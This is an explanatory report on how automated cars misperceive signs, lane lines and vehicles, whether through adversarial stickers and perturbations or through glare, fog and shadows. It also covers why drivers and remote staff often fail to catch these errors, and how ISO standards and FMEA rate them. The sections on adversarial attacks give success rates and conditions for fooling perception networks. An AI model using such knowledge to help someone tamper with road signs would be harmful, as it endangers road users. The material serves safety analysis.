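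One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, three times each. In 28 of them, the altered sign had no effect. In the other two, the car that recognised both kinds of sign missed the stop sign every time, although it read all the altered speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original studies had reported when transferring perturbations from one research network to another. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had no effect on any of the four cars. Its inventors had earlier reported success against a commercial car but did not name the model.

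Three tries are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A perturbation that works 70% of the time will succeed on all three tries about a third of the time, and one that works 30% of the time will fail on all three equally often. The pattern across all 30 combinations is more informative than the result for any one of them.

The researchers traced part of the difference to a kind of memory that lasts much longer than ordinary tracking. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it.

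Such a memory makes it much harder to hide a sign than to make a false one appear. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign, and a perturbation has a 50% chance of working each time. To hide a real sign, it must work all five times, a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car register a false sign, it only has to work once, a chance of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When Wang and colleagues rescored older methods this way, some that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time dropped to 6.6% or less.

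If a car reads the sunlit speed-limit sign correctly once and then loses it in the glare, this kind of memory would protect the driver. It could also preserve a single misreading long after the glare has gone. The memory experiments used signs that disappeared, so they don't show what such a car does when it reads the same sign first as 50 and then as 30.

Other features of the test limit how far its results apply to ordinary driving. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. From 50 metres away, a car at that speed has about 22 seconds to recognise a sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the low speed probably made the signs harder to hide. The team judged each result by the sign shown on the dashboard, not by whether the car braked. They estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US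 in 2023, but that figure counts every car from the brands concerned, including models they did not test.

By contrast, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an older paper, describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently misled a commercial recognition system in real driving. The experiment covered one system and tried to make the car misread a sign, which may be easier than hiding one. Together, the two studies suggest that production cars can be vulnerable, but that a perturbation that works on one car will probably fail on another.

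### When the error feeds back into the driving

Misjudging a distance can affect braking more directly than misreading a sign. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the network that openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. In recorded videos, they changed the part of each frame that showed that car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by an average of 0.30 metres, and the most effective deliberate perturbation shifted it by an average of 34.45 metres. A car 15 metres ahead would seem to be about 49 metres away, and a system that relied on the estimate would drive closer to it. Between 40 and 60 metres, the same perturbation caused an average error of 8.11 metres.

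The team also tested a stop-sign detector and got almost the opposite result. The detector found 89% of the signs under the perturbation that had most damaged the distance estimates, but only 63% under random noise. A change that barely affects one network can seriously disrupt another, so a car's resistance to a perturbation in one task is weak evidence that it will resist the same perturbation in another.

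These tests used recorded video, so the network's errors could not change what appeared in later frames. On the road, an error that makes a car speed up also changes the next frame, because the vehicle ahead looks larger as the car gets closer. That change may correct the network's estimate or make it worse. A test that includes this feedback is called closed-loop.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests of two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Each model drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The researchers disturbed the camera images but not the other sensors. They used blur, coloured strips, and numerically small perturbations (ε of 4 or 8) designed to fill the image with objects that were not there.

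The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. Transfuser scored 100 with clean images. With blur in every frame, it had 11 collisions, ran three red lights, got stuck after 65% of the route and scored 0.13. Interfuser's score dropped from 74 to 1.5. The researchers report these as falls of up to 99%.

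Even when only one frame in 11 was blurred, or about two per second, Transfuser had two collisions and scored 36. A modular car with Apollo's tracker settings could ignore single missed frames like these, but Transfuser has no separate tracker.

The other results are harder to interpret. Transfuser scored 23 when the researchers applied the perturbation with ε = 4 to every frame, but 1 when they applied it to every fourth frame. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine tests with coloured strips. It scored lower with clean images because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The researchers suggest that the effect of a distortion depends largely on whether it happens to cover something important. Chance in the traffic probably matters as well. The scores seem to come from single runs, since 36, for example, is exactly what two collisions with vehicles produce. One chance collision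 can lower a score by 40 points, so most of the differences between conditions mean little. Luck is a much less likely explanation for eleven collisions in about 730 metres.

Sahu and colleagues point out that people would easily notice the strongest distortions. This is true of someone looking at the camera image, but a driver looking through the windscreen would see a clear road.

### Altered signs in fog and low sun

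In practice a damaged or altered sign will sometimes stand in bad weather, and few experiments have combined the two. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did so at NIST, the US standards agency. They measured how far away a detector must recognise a stop sign for the car to stop comfortably. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

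s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). In the simulations, the team averaged the confidence of five detectors and checked whether it had reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. They ran about 2,000 scenarios. Many caused no problem, and the researchers chose the examples below to illustrate failures.

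| Simulated scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, low sun directly ahead | 0.40 |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 |
| Clean sign partly behind a parked ambulance, clear weather | about 0 |
| Clean sign partly behind a tree, heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 |

Without a result for a clean sign in the same foggy scene, we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.02 the alteration caused, or whether fog and tampering are especially dangerous together. Fog also lowered confidence when the team tested clean signs. In clear weather, the parked ambulance did more harm than the altered sign, though nobody had put it there to deceive the car.

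The team used the dry-road stopping distance even in the scenes with rain. On a wet road, a car would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away, so the rain results are probably too favourable. Other choices make the results look worse than they might be in a car. A late detection may lead to hard braking rather than a missed stop, and a low average can hide one detector that found the sign easily.

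Vassilev and colleagues also recorded two approaches in a real car, with a person at the controls and a pedestrian standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, average confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. At 10 mph, confidence rose early, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The car would cover those three metres in about 0.7 seconds, or 14 frames at 20 frames a second. If the detections vanished for that long, a tracker with Apollo's settings would drop the sign and have to find it again, while the one with a limit of 40 frames would keep it.

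### Shadows, tyre marks and reflections

A self-driving car steers by the lane lines continuously, so even a brief error in detecting them can move it sideways. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 natural changes that can hide a lane line or look like one, including cracks, repaired tarmac, tyre marks, shadows of fences, reflections on a wet road and vehicles that cover the markings. They built the scenes in the CARLA driving simulator and asked 100 people to rate how natural the images looked. The images scored an average of 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for real photographs, so most of these changes would not stand out to a driver.

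Accuracy fell by an average of 5.27 percentage points across seven lane detectors. Accuracy here is the share of points along a line that a detector places within 20 pixels of the right position. A stricter score, which counts a line only if more than 85% of its points are right, fell by an average of 10.49 percentage points. The loss of accuracy ranged from 2.51 percentage points at the mildest level of change to 19.07 at the most severe. Applying two kinds of change at once instead of one increased the loss only slightly, from 7.5 to 8.9 percentage points, for the detector the team tested.

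Shadows hurt these detectors most, lowering their scores by 7.20 points. Vision-language models built for driving, which the team scored on their answers to questions, lost only 0.56 points in shadow and did worst when traffic hid the markings. A newer type of model may therefore handle shadows better but still have trouble with hidden markings.

The team then let openpilot drive through eight of the scenes in the simulator. A failure meant that the car moved more than 0.285 metres to the side within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, this happened in 92.31% of frames, and with tyre marks, the car drove into a wall. LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, failed in 77.5% of cases with the natural changes and in 11.25% without them.

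A collision with a wall is a failure, but a deviation of 0.285 metres may not be. It could put a wheel on the line in a narrow lane, but a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The cars started only 5 to 10 metres before the altered stretch, so the software had little input from normal road before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes that were likely to mislead a lane detector, so the percentages do not measure how often a car would meet such a scene.

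The paper's "real-world" tests used two small robots on a table-top track. The first completed 32 of 40 runs on a clean track and 9 of 40 with shadows or imitation road damage. The second completed 23 of 40 and 4 of 40. Both drops are large, but the second robot failed more than two runs in five even on a clean track, which makes it a poor stand-in for a production car.

### What carries over to public roads

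There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker could repeat the most dramatic results on a public road. Most come from simulators or recorded video and from a handful of networks, some of them old. The 2023 simulations, for example, used YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. The perturbations that made the simulated car run stop signs required full knowledge of its detector, and those that changed openpilot's distance estimates required control over the images. An attacker with only a printed sign and an unfamiliar car is in the position of the researchers on the parking roof, whose signs failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

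Some of these doubts are weaker than they seem. Simulators can make a car look safer than it is, as well as less safe. Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera at speed. The tests on the four production cars used methods designed for other networks, yet one car still missed two of the altered stop signs every time. In the 2023 simulations, one redesign raised the average failure rate from zero to about 70%. It would be unwise to assume that other methods will fail because some published ones have.

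The objection that an attacker would need to know the car's software does not apply to natural changes, such as sunlight on a sign or an ambulance parked ahead. The evidence on natural changes also has the weaknesses of simulation and small samples, but these changes happen on roads every day. That makes them the more pressing problem for ordinary drivers, even though deliberate perturbations produce more striking numbers.

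None of these studies cites a crash on a public road that investigators traced to a deliberate perturbation, and it is not established that one has ever happened. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a crash that followed a misread sign would look like any other perception error unless someone had kept the camera images and examined the sign. Stickers are also easy to remove. Natural causes are better documented. Zhang and colleagues cite US and UK crash databases that list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. Those databases cover ordinary traffic, so they show that such conditions contribute to crashes, but not how often they mislead a car's software.

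## Why a human overseer may not notice the error

Companies that rely on drivers, safety drivers or remote staff assume that when the software gets something wrong, a person will put it right. For that to happen, the person must have a cue that something is wrong, must be attending to it, must understand what it means and must be able to act in time. The chance of catching an error is then a product:

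P(catch) = P(cue) × P(attends) × P(understands) × P(acts in time)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step works 90% of the time, the overseer catches only about 66% of errors.

This chain starts late when an unnoticed change in the input causes the error. The driver in the sunlit-sign example can detect the error only from the dashboard and the car's acceleration. By contrast, a driver who sees a lorry pulling out of a side road can brake before the car responds, without knowing whether the software detected the lorry.

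Most evidence about overseers comes from errors with more obvious causes, such as fog, a crossing lorry or a stopped school bus. Investigators have not shown that a tiny or deliberate perturbation caused any of the crashes and traffic violations described below. These cases are still relevant because the same drivers and remote workers would have to catch an error caused by a perturbation, and they would have fewer clues that something was wrong.

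### What the dashboard leaves out

A display can supply the missing cue by showing the driver when perception is performing poorly. For example, many cars with lane keeping assist, which steers to keep the car between the lines, have an icon that shows whether the system has detected the lane markings.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, examined how far drivers can trust that icon. They used 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 car models, eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. For each second, they had the displayed status, the force the driver applied to the steering wheel, and the confidence of a second vision system, openpilot's software, running on a separate device that filmed the same road from behind the windscreen.

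Nobody had recorded whether the markings were really hard to see at each moment, so the researchers inferred it with a latent-class model. Such a model assumes that every second belongs to one of two hidden states, in this case good or degraded visibility of the markings, and that each signal is an imperfect sign of the state. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no test is perfect. If π is the share of degraded seconds and the signals err independently, the probability of a given combination of display (o), camera confidence (c) and steering (i) is

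P(o, c, i) = π × P(o | degraded) × P(c | degraded) × P(i | degraded) + (1 − π) × P(o | good) × P(c | good) × P(i | good)

An algorithm then finds the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. It estimated that 13% of the seconds were in the degraded state. The display reported "not detected" in 47% of these, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 62%.

The researchers also looked at stretches of at least two seconds in which the second system's confidence stayed low. In half of them, the display never reported a problem. In the other half, it usually reported one within the first second.

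| Make | Degraded seconds the display reported | Low-confidence stretches with no report | Silent seconds per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 46% | 50% | 271 |
| Hyundai | 44% | 54% | 209 |
| Honda (one model) | 79% | 10% | 37 |

A silent second is one in which the display shows "detected" while the second system's confidence is low. In 78% of silent seconds the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn, so a missing report probably mattered little. In the other 22%, or about 48 seconds per hour, the driver left the steering to the car. Over the next three seconds, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more than when the car was steering and both systems agreed that the lane was visible. This comparison adjusts for speed, bends and vehicle model. Without the adjustment, the car's position shifted by more than 50 centimetres in 46% of these silent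 seconds and 6% of the seconds in which the systems agreed.

The 47% estimate assumes that the three signals err independently, which can't be checked with these data. Three yes-or-no signals can form eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies, and the model needs all seven to fit its seven unknowns. A scene that is hard for one camera may well be hard for the other. When Yang and colleagues allowed for such a link, the estimate fell to between 39% and 45%. A direct count without the model gives a similar figure of 45% (the display reported "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds with low confidence).

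However, that count uses openpilot's confidence as the reference. The car's own camera may still detect a line that openpilot has lost, in which case "detected" is correct. The lane position measurements also came from openpilot, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low, so some of the extra 60% may be measurement error. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable, but they describe the result as an association. They also chose recordings of difficult driving, so a normal commute would probably contain fewer silent seconds.

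A display that reported more problems would not necessarily help. This one also reported "not detected" in 16% of the seconds with good visibility, and as a result only 30% of its reports were right. On an easy road where 1% of seconds are degraded, the same error rates would make about 3% of reports right:

0.01 × 0.47 / (0.01 × 0.47 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 0.03

Drivers have good reason to ignore a display like that. In the study, they seemed to steer in response to the road rather than the icon. They steered strongly more often after a "not detected" report, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the bends ahead.

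### Watching a car that usually gets it right

An overseer who isn't looking will miss even a good cue. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less and react more slowly, a pattern known as automation complacency. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern partly to having too little to do. It also describes research in which people who had less control over a machine felt less responsible for what it did.

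Silent failures make the problem worse because no alarm brings the driver's attention back. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, lane keeping failed without warning, and drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In the other, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

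Two fatal crashes show how this can happen. In May 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the lorry driver had failed to yield and that the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also blamed the car's design, which let him disengage from driving for long periods.

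In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone for much of that time. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers.

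In both crashes, someone watching the road would have seen a sign of danger. A lorry across a highway is an obvious hazard to a person, however the software classifies it. Better attention might therefore have prevented both deaths, but it would help less with an error that occurs when the person sees nothing unusual.

Driver monitoring systems are meant to keep drivers attentive. Some measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and others use a camera to follow the head and eyes. After the Williston crash, the NTSB called steering force a poor measure of engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A camera is better at detecting a driver reading a phone, but it can't show whether a driver facing forward has noticed that the car is about to do something wrong. In the earlier example, a driver could look straight at the sunlit sign, pass the monitor's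 checks and have no idea that the car had read it as 50.

The effectiveness of driver monitoring also depends on whether the company reviews the recordings and what it allows drivers to do. Uber's test car had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the recordings. NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to list every activity it considers acceptable while its Full Self-Driving system is on. The letter cites a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" when a driver asked about texting with the system on. A monitor that enforced that rule would allow a driver to look at a phone in some traffic.

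### Fog that the driver can see

Drivers can also watch the road carefully and still misunderstand the situation. A driver may see fog, dust or low sun without knowing that it has stopped the car from detecting the vehicle ahead. If the car keeps driving smoothly, it appears to be working properly.

NHTSA is investigating this possibility in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, despite its name, that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

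The cars had a program to recognise degraded vision and warn the driver, but NHTSA suspects that it failed silently along with the perception it was checking. Tesla began updating the program in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who doesn't know the system is impaired has no particular reason to take over, and one who doesn't know that intervening is their responsibility may wait for the car to act.

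In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the system's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers. A company could have a sensible reason to soften an alert, such as frequent false alarms, but the drivers who most need the alert are those looking elsewhere, and they are less likely to notice a quieter one.

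The inquiry began in October 2024, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August, and still described the defect as alleged.

### The last second

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested altered signs, measured how often attentive drivers catch a silent failure and how much time they have left. They put 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator that imitated driving with assistance on city streets. Each driver met six hazards that the car neither responded to nor warned about. Three were in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

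The published totals cover 218 failures, although 48 drivers facing six each would make 288. Drivers took over in 186 cases and missed 32, or about 15%. The average time left before the collision at takeover was 1.1 seconds. If that average counts the misses as zero, the drivers who took over averaged about 1.3 seconds.

The simulated streets were urban. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) would cover 33 metres in the same 1.1 seconds. The formula in the previous section gives a braking distance of 62 metres at that speed on dry asphalt, excluding reaction time. A driver who braked fully with 33 metres left would still hit a stationary object at about 74 km/h unless they steered around it.

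The takeover time was much longer. Each failure lasted around ten seconds, from when the hazard or a clue to it came into view until the collision, so the average takeover came after roughly nine seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 270 metres in that time. Slow reactions explain only part of the delay. Some pedestrians were still hidden for much of the time, and a driver who sees a hazard early has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to brake by itself. Drivers who took over at every hazard would gain little from the automation, but waiting to see whether the car responds leaves them less time to act if it doesn't.

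The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night, and drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare. The odds were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. The paper's results show lower self-rated awareness at night, but its discussion says awareness was higher. The takeover figures fit the finding of lower awareness better.

The experiment also tested whether a display could help. Some drivers saw boxes projected onto the road view around each object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Others saw the car's planned path, which might run through the pedestrian, and a third group saw both. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than those with no display. Adding the path to the boxes raised trust but lowered awareness, perhaps because the view became too crowded.

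No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. There was an indirect effect, in which displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more takeovers. This is plausible, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, so a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might well report having been alert.

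The team also recorded brain activity, hoping that cars could one day use it to detect whether a driver understands the situation. Higher awareness went with weaker alpha waves, a rhythm that usually fades when people pay visual attention. But higher awareness also went with a longer gap between the peak of this brain response and the first muscle activity, so noticing a problem did not immediately lead to movement. The researchers warn that such recordings are noisy in real cars, and a driver-monitoring system based on them is still a long way off.

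### Hands that are already steering

If drivers are slow to notice errors, one remedy is to keep their hands involved in the steering all the time. George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing the steering. In the first, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the second, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take control.

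The 24 participants, students and researchers aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a country road, overtaking slower traffic. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they had no pedals. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, simulating a failure to detect it. The experimenters had told participants beforehand that the system might make detection errors and that they would need to step in.

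Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering, by 1.33 standard deviations on average, and kept a slightly longer minimum time to collision. The reaction times are not quite comparable, though, because with shared steering the measurement ended when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, while in the other mode it ended when the driver pushed hard enough to disengage the automation. The longer time to collision is better evidence of a real benefit, but that difference was much smaller.

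Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to say they had more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger movement of the wheel, which may feel more like being in charge. Whatever the reason, drivers' confidence in their ability to step in seems a poor guide to how quickly they will do so.

The researchers treat their findings as preliminary because the group was small and uniform and the automation was deliberately simple. Shared steering also would not help the driver in the sunlit-sign example, because the error affects the car's speed. That driver would need to feel what the car was about to do through the accelerator or brake pedal.

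### When the overseer is in another city

Nobody sits behind the wheel of a robotaxi, so a remote worker has to learn of an error over a network. Remote assistance usually starts when the car requests help. If the software misreads a scene but assigns that reading high confidence, the car may not send a request, and the worker may never learn of the error.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a car did request human help. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo robotaxi met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in this situation.

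The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its system then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the worker had a poor view, misunderstood the question or simply made a mistake.

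The robotaxi had correctly stopped, and the worker's answer set it moving again. Remote oversight therefore caused a violation that the software would have avoided, for at least a little longer, by waiting. A person who sees a scene through the car's cameras and has to answer yes or no may know less about it than someone at the roadside. But being there did not guarantee a better result, since five other vehicles, all of which the NTSB describes as passenger vehicles, also passed the bus during the same stop.

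The January case was one of a series. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings by the time Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

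The defect behind the recall could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. Only the 12 January case has a published account of a remote worker giving a wrong answer, which isn't enough to blame remote staff for the whole series. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

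Delay limits what remote staff can do even when they understand the scene. Suppose a worker needs five seconds to open a request, look at the video and reply. In that time, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres. Remote advice therefore suits a stopped car, which only has to wait, much better than one that is about to hit something. A remote driver steers the car directly and has no request to open, but the video and controls lag. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second of lag.

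In another case the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had begun to brake on its own, so this isn't evidence of a perception error. A worker watching the video at that moment would have had almost no time to intervene.

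A company could have remote staff watch the cars continuously instead of waiting for questions. They would face the same monotony as a safety driver, and if each person oversaw many cars, they could not watch every road at once. Even constant watching would not reveal that the car had misread an altered sign if the sign looked normal on the screen.

### The errors that people do catch

Crash investigations give a one-sided picture of human supervision. When a driver brakes in time, there is no crash for the NTSB to investigate, so we can't use the Williston and Tempe crashes to estimate how often supervision works. The same is true of the nine Tesla crashes, and that count may be too low, because NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

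The experiments are more encouraging. Drivers caught about 85% of the silent failures in the simulator, and many of the failures they missed involved hazards that would be hard for anyone. In the lane-keeping study, the driver was already steering in most of the silent seconds. Drivers also don't always have to understand the error, since someone who feels the car going too fast can brake without knowing that it misread a sign.

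However, the 85% is probably too high for everyday driving. Wang and colleagues gave drivers a practice failure, then six more in one session, with a questionnaire after each. A commuter might go months without a dangerous error and not expect one. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the fear of a real crash, which might make some people more alert and others slower to act.

Better software can make errors harder to catch, because a driver who rarely sees one may become less alert. Suppose a car makes one dangerous silent error every 10,000 kilometres and its driver catches 85% of them. One error gets through about every 67,000 kilometres. If better software makes a tenth as many errors and the driver stays equally alert, that distance rises to about 670,000 kilometres. But if the driver's catch rate drops to 50%, it rises only to 200,000 kilometres, so the car is still safer than before,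 but by a factor of three instead of ten.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly catch rates fall as errors become rarer. But carmakers must make this kind of judgement before a car goes on sale, when they rate a hazard's controllability, meaning the assumed ability of the driver or others to avoid harm.

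## How failure analyses classify such errors

A safety team has to classify an error before it can rate controllability, because each car safety standard covers different causes. A car might misread a 30 sign as 50 because a damaged memory chip corrupts the image, low sun reflects off the sign, or someone has put a sticker on the sign to cause this error. In every case, the software outputs "50" and the car speeds up in the same way.

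| Cause of the wrong reading | Type of cause | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged memory chip | Malfunction | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun on the sign | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| Sticker meant to deceive cars | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

A malfunction is a departure from the design, such as broken hardware or a programming mistake. ISO 26262 covers hazards that malfunctions cause, on the assumption that a car working as designed is safe. When low sun causes the error, nothing has malfunctioned, because the camera recorded the light that reached it and the network did the calculation that its weights prescribe. The error comes from what engineers call a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design that can cause harm although nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers such limits. It excludes the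 faults that ISO 26262 covers and cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) accepts that one could regard a functional insufficiency as a kind of design fault, but distinguishes the two because they need different remedies. For example, a new memory chip would fix a corrupted image, but a new camera of the same type would still record a streak of sunlight.

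A team analysing a car before its release starts from a possible cause, so it knows which standard applies. An investigator who finds "50" in a log after an incident may not be able to tell which standard applies if nobody kept the camera image and the hardware records. For a sticker, the investigator also needs to know what the person who put it there intended.

### Rating a failure with no history

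Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older than all three standards, and engineers still use it alongside them. A team lists the parts of a system, writes down the ways each part could fail (its failure modes), and traces the causes and effects of each one. In the traditional version, the team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how often the cause arises, and detection (D) how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem. The product is the risk priority number:

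RPN = S × O × D

Failure mode and effects analysis works well for a camera cable. A break is a familiar failure mode, the supplier has records of how often it happens, and the loss of the picture is obvious. With invented ratings of 6 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 1 for detection, the risk priority number is their product, 12.

A misread speed limit sign is hard to rate because the severity depends on the specific mistake. Reading 50 as 30 holds up the traffic behind, while reading 30 as 50 endangers people crossing the street. Analysts can record "reads the wrong limit" as a single failure mode, but a classifier with 12 speed limits can confuse them in 12 × 11 = 132 ways. Even a list of all 132 would omit possible causes, such as sunlight or stickers.

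Occurrence is hard to rate because the error has no stable frequency. The sun may line up with a particular sign for a few minutes a day in some weeks of the year, and at different times in another town. A software update changes the network's weights, and therefore which signs it misreads. If someone puts stickers on signs to cause the error, that person determines how often it occurs.

The detection rating can also mislead. In a traditional design FMEA, it refers to checks before release, so a team with a large collection of test images might give a good rating even though the collection contains no signs in glare. In 2019, US and German industry groups published a supplementary method for rating monitoring while the car is in use, including monitoring by the driver. A silent failure deserves the worst rating under this method, but a team might give it a good one by reasoning that the driver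 can read the sign too. This reasoning is mistaken because the driver cannot see how the software interpreted the sign.

Suppose two teams both rate the severity of the misreading at 8. One rates occurrence at 2 and detection at 3, and multiplies the three ratings to get 48. The other rates them at 8 and 9, and gets 576. Neither team has the data to show that the other is wrong.

FMEA also normally considers one failure at a time. In the example, harm requires a misread sign, a van that turns off, a pedestrian in the road and a driver who notices too late. Only the misreading would appear on a list of failures.

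### What the driver's rating decides

ISO 26262 brings the driver in through a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The team defines the system, lists the ways it could malfunction, combines each one with driving situations, and rates the result. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out the scales:

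- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It refers to the driving situation, such as a street where people cross, and not to how often the part fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Hazards below A are labeled QM (quality management), meaning the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. When all three ratings are 1 or higher, the level in the official table follows from their sum. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower is QM.

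If a malfunction makes the car accelerate to 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone where people often cross, a team might rate it S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. The level then depends on controllability.

| Controllability | Sum | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

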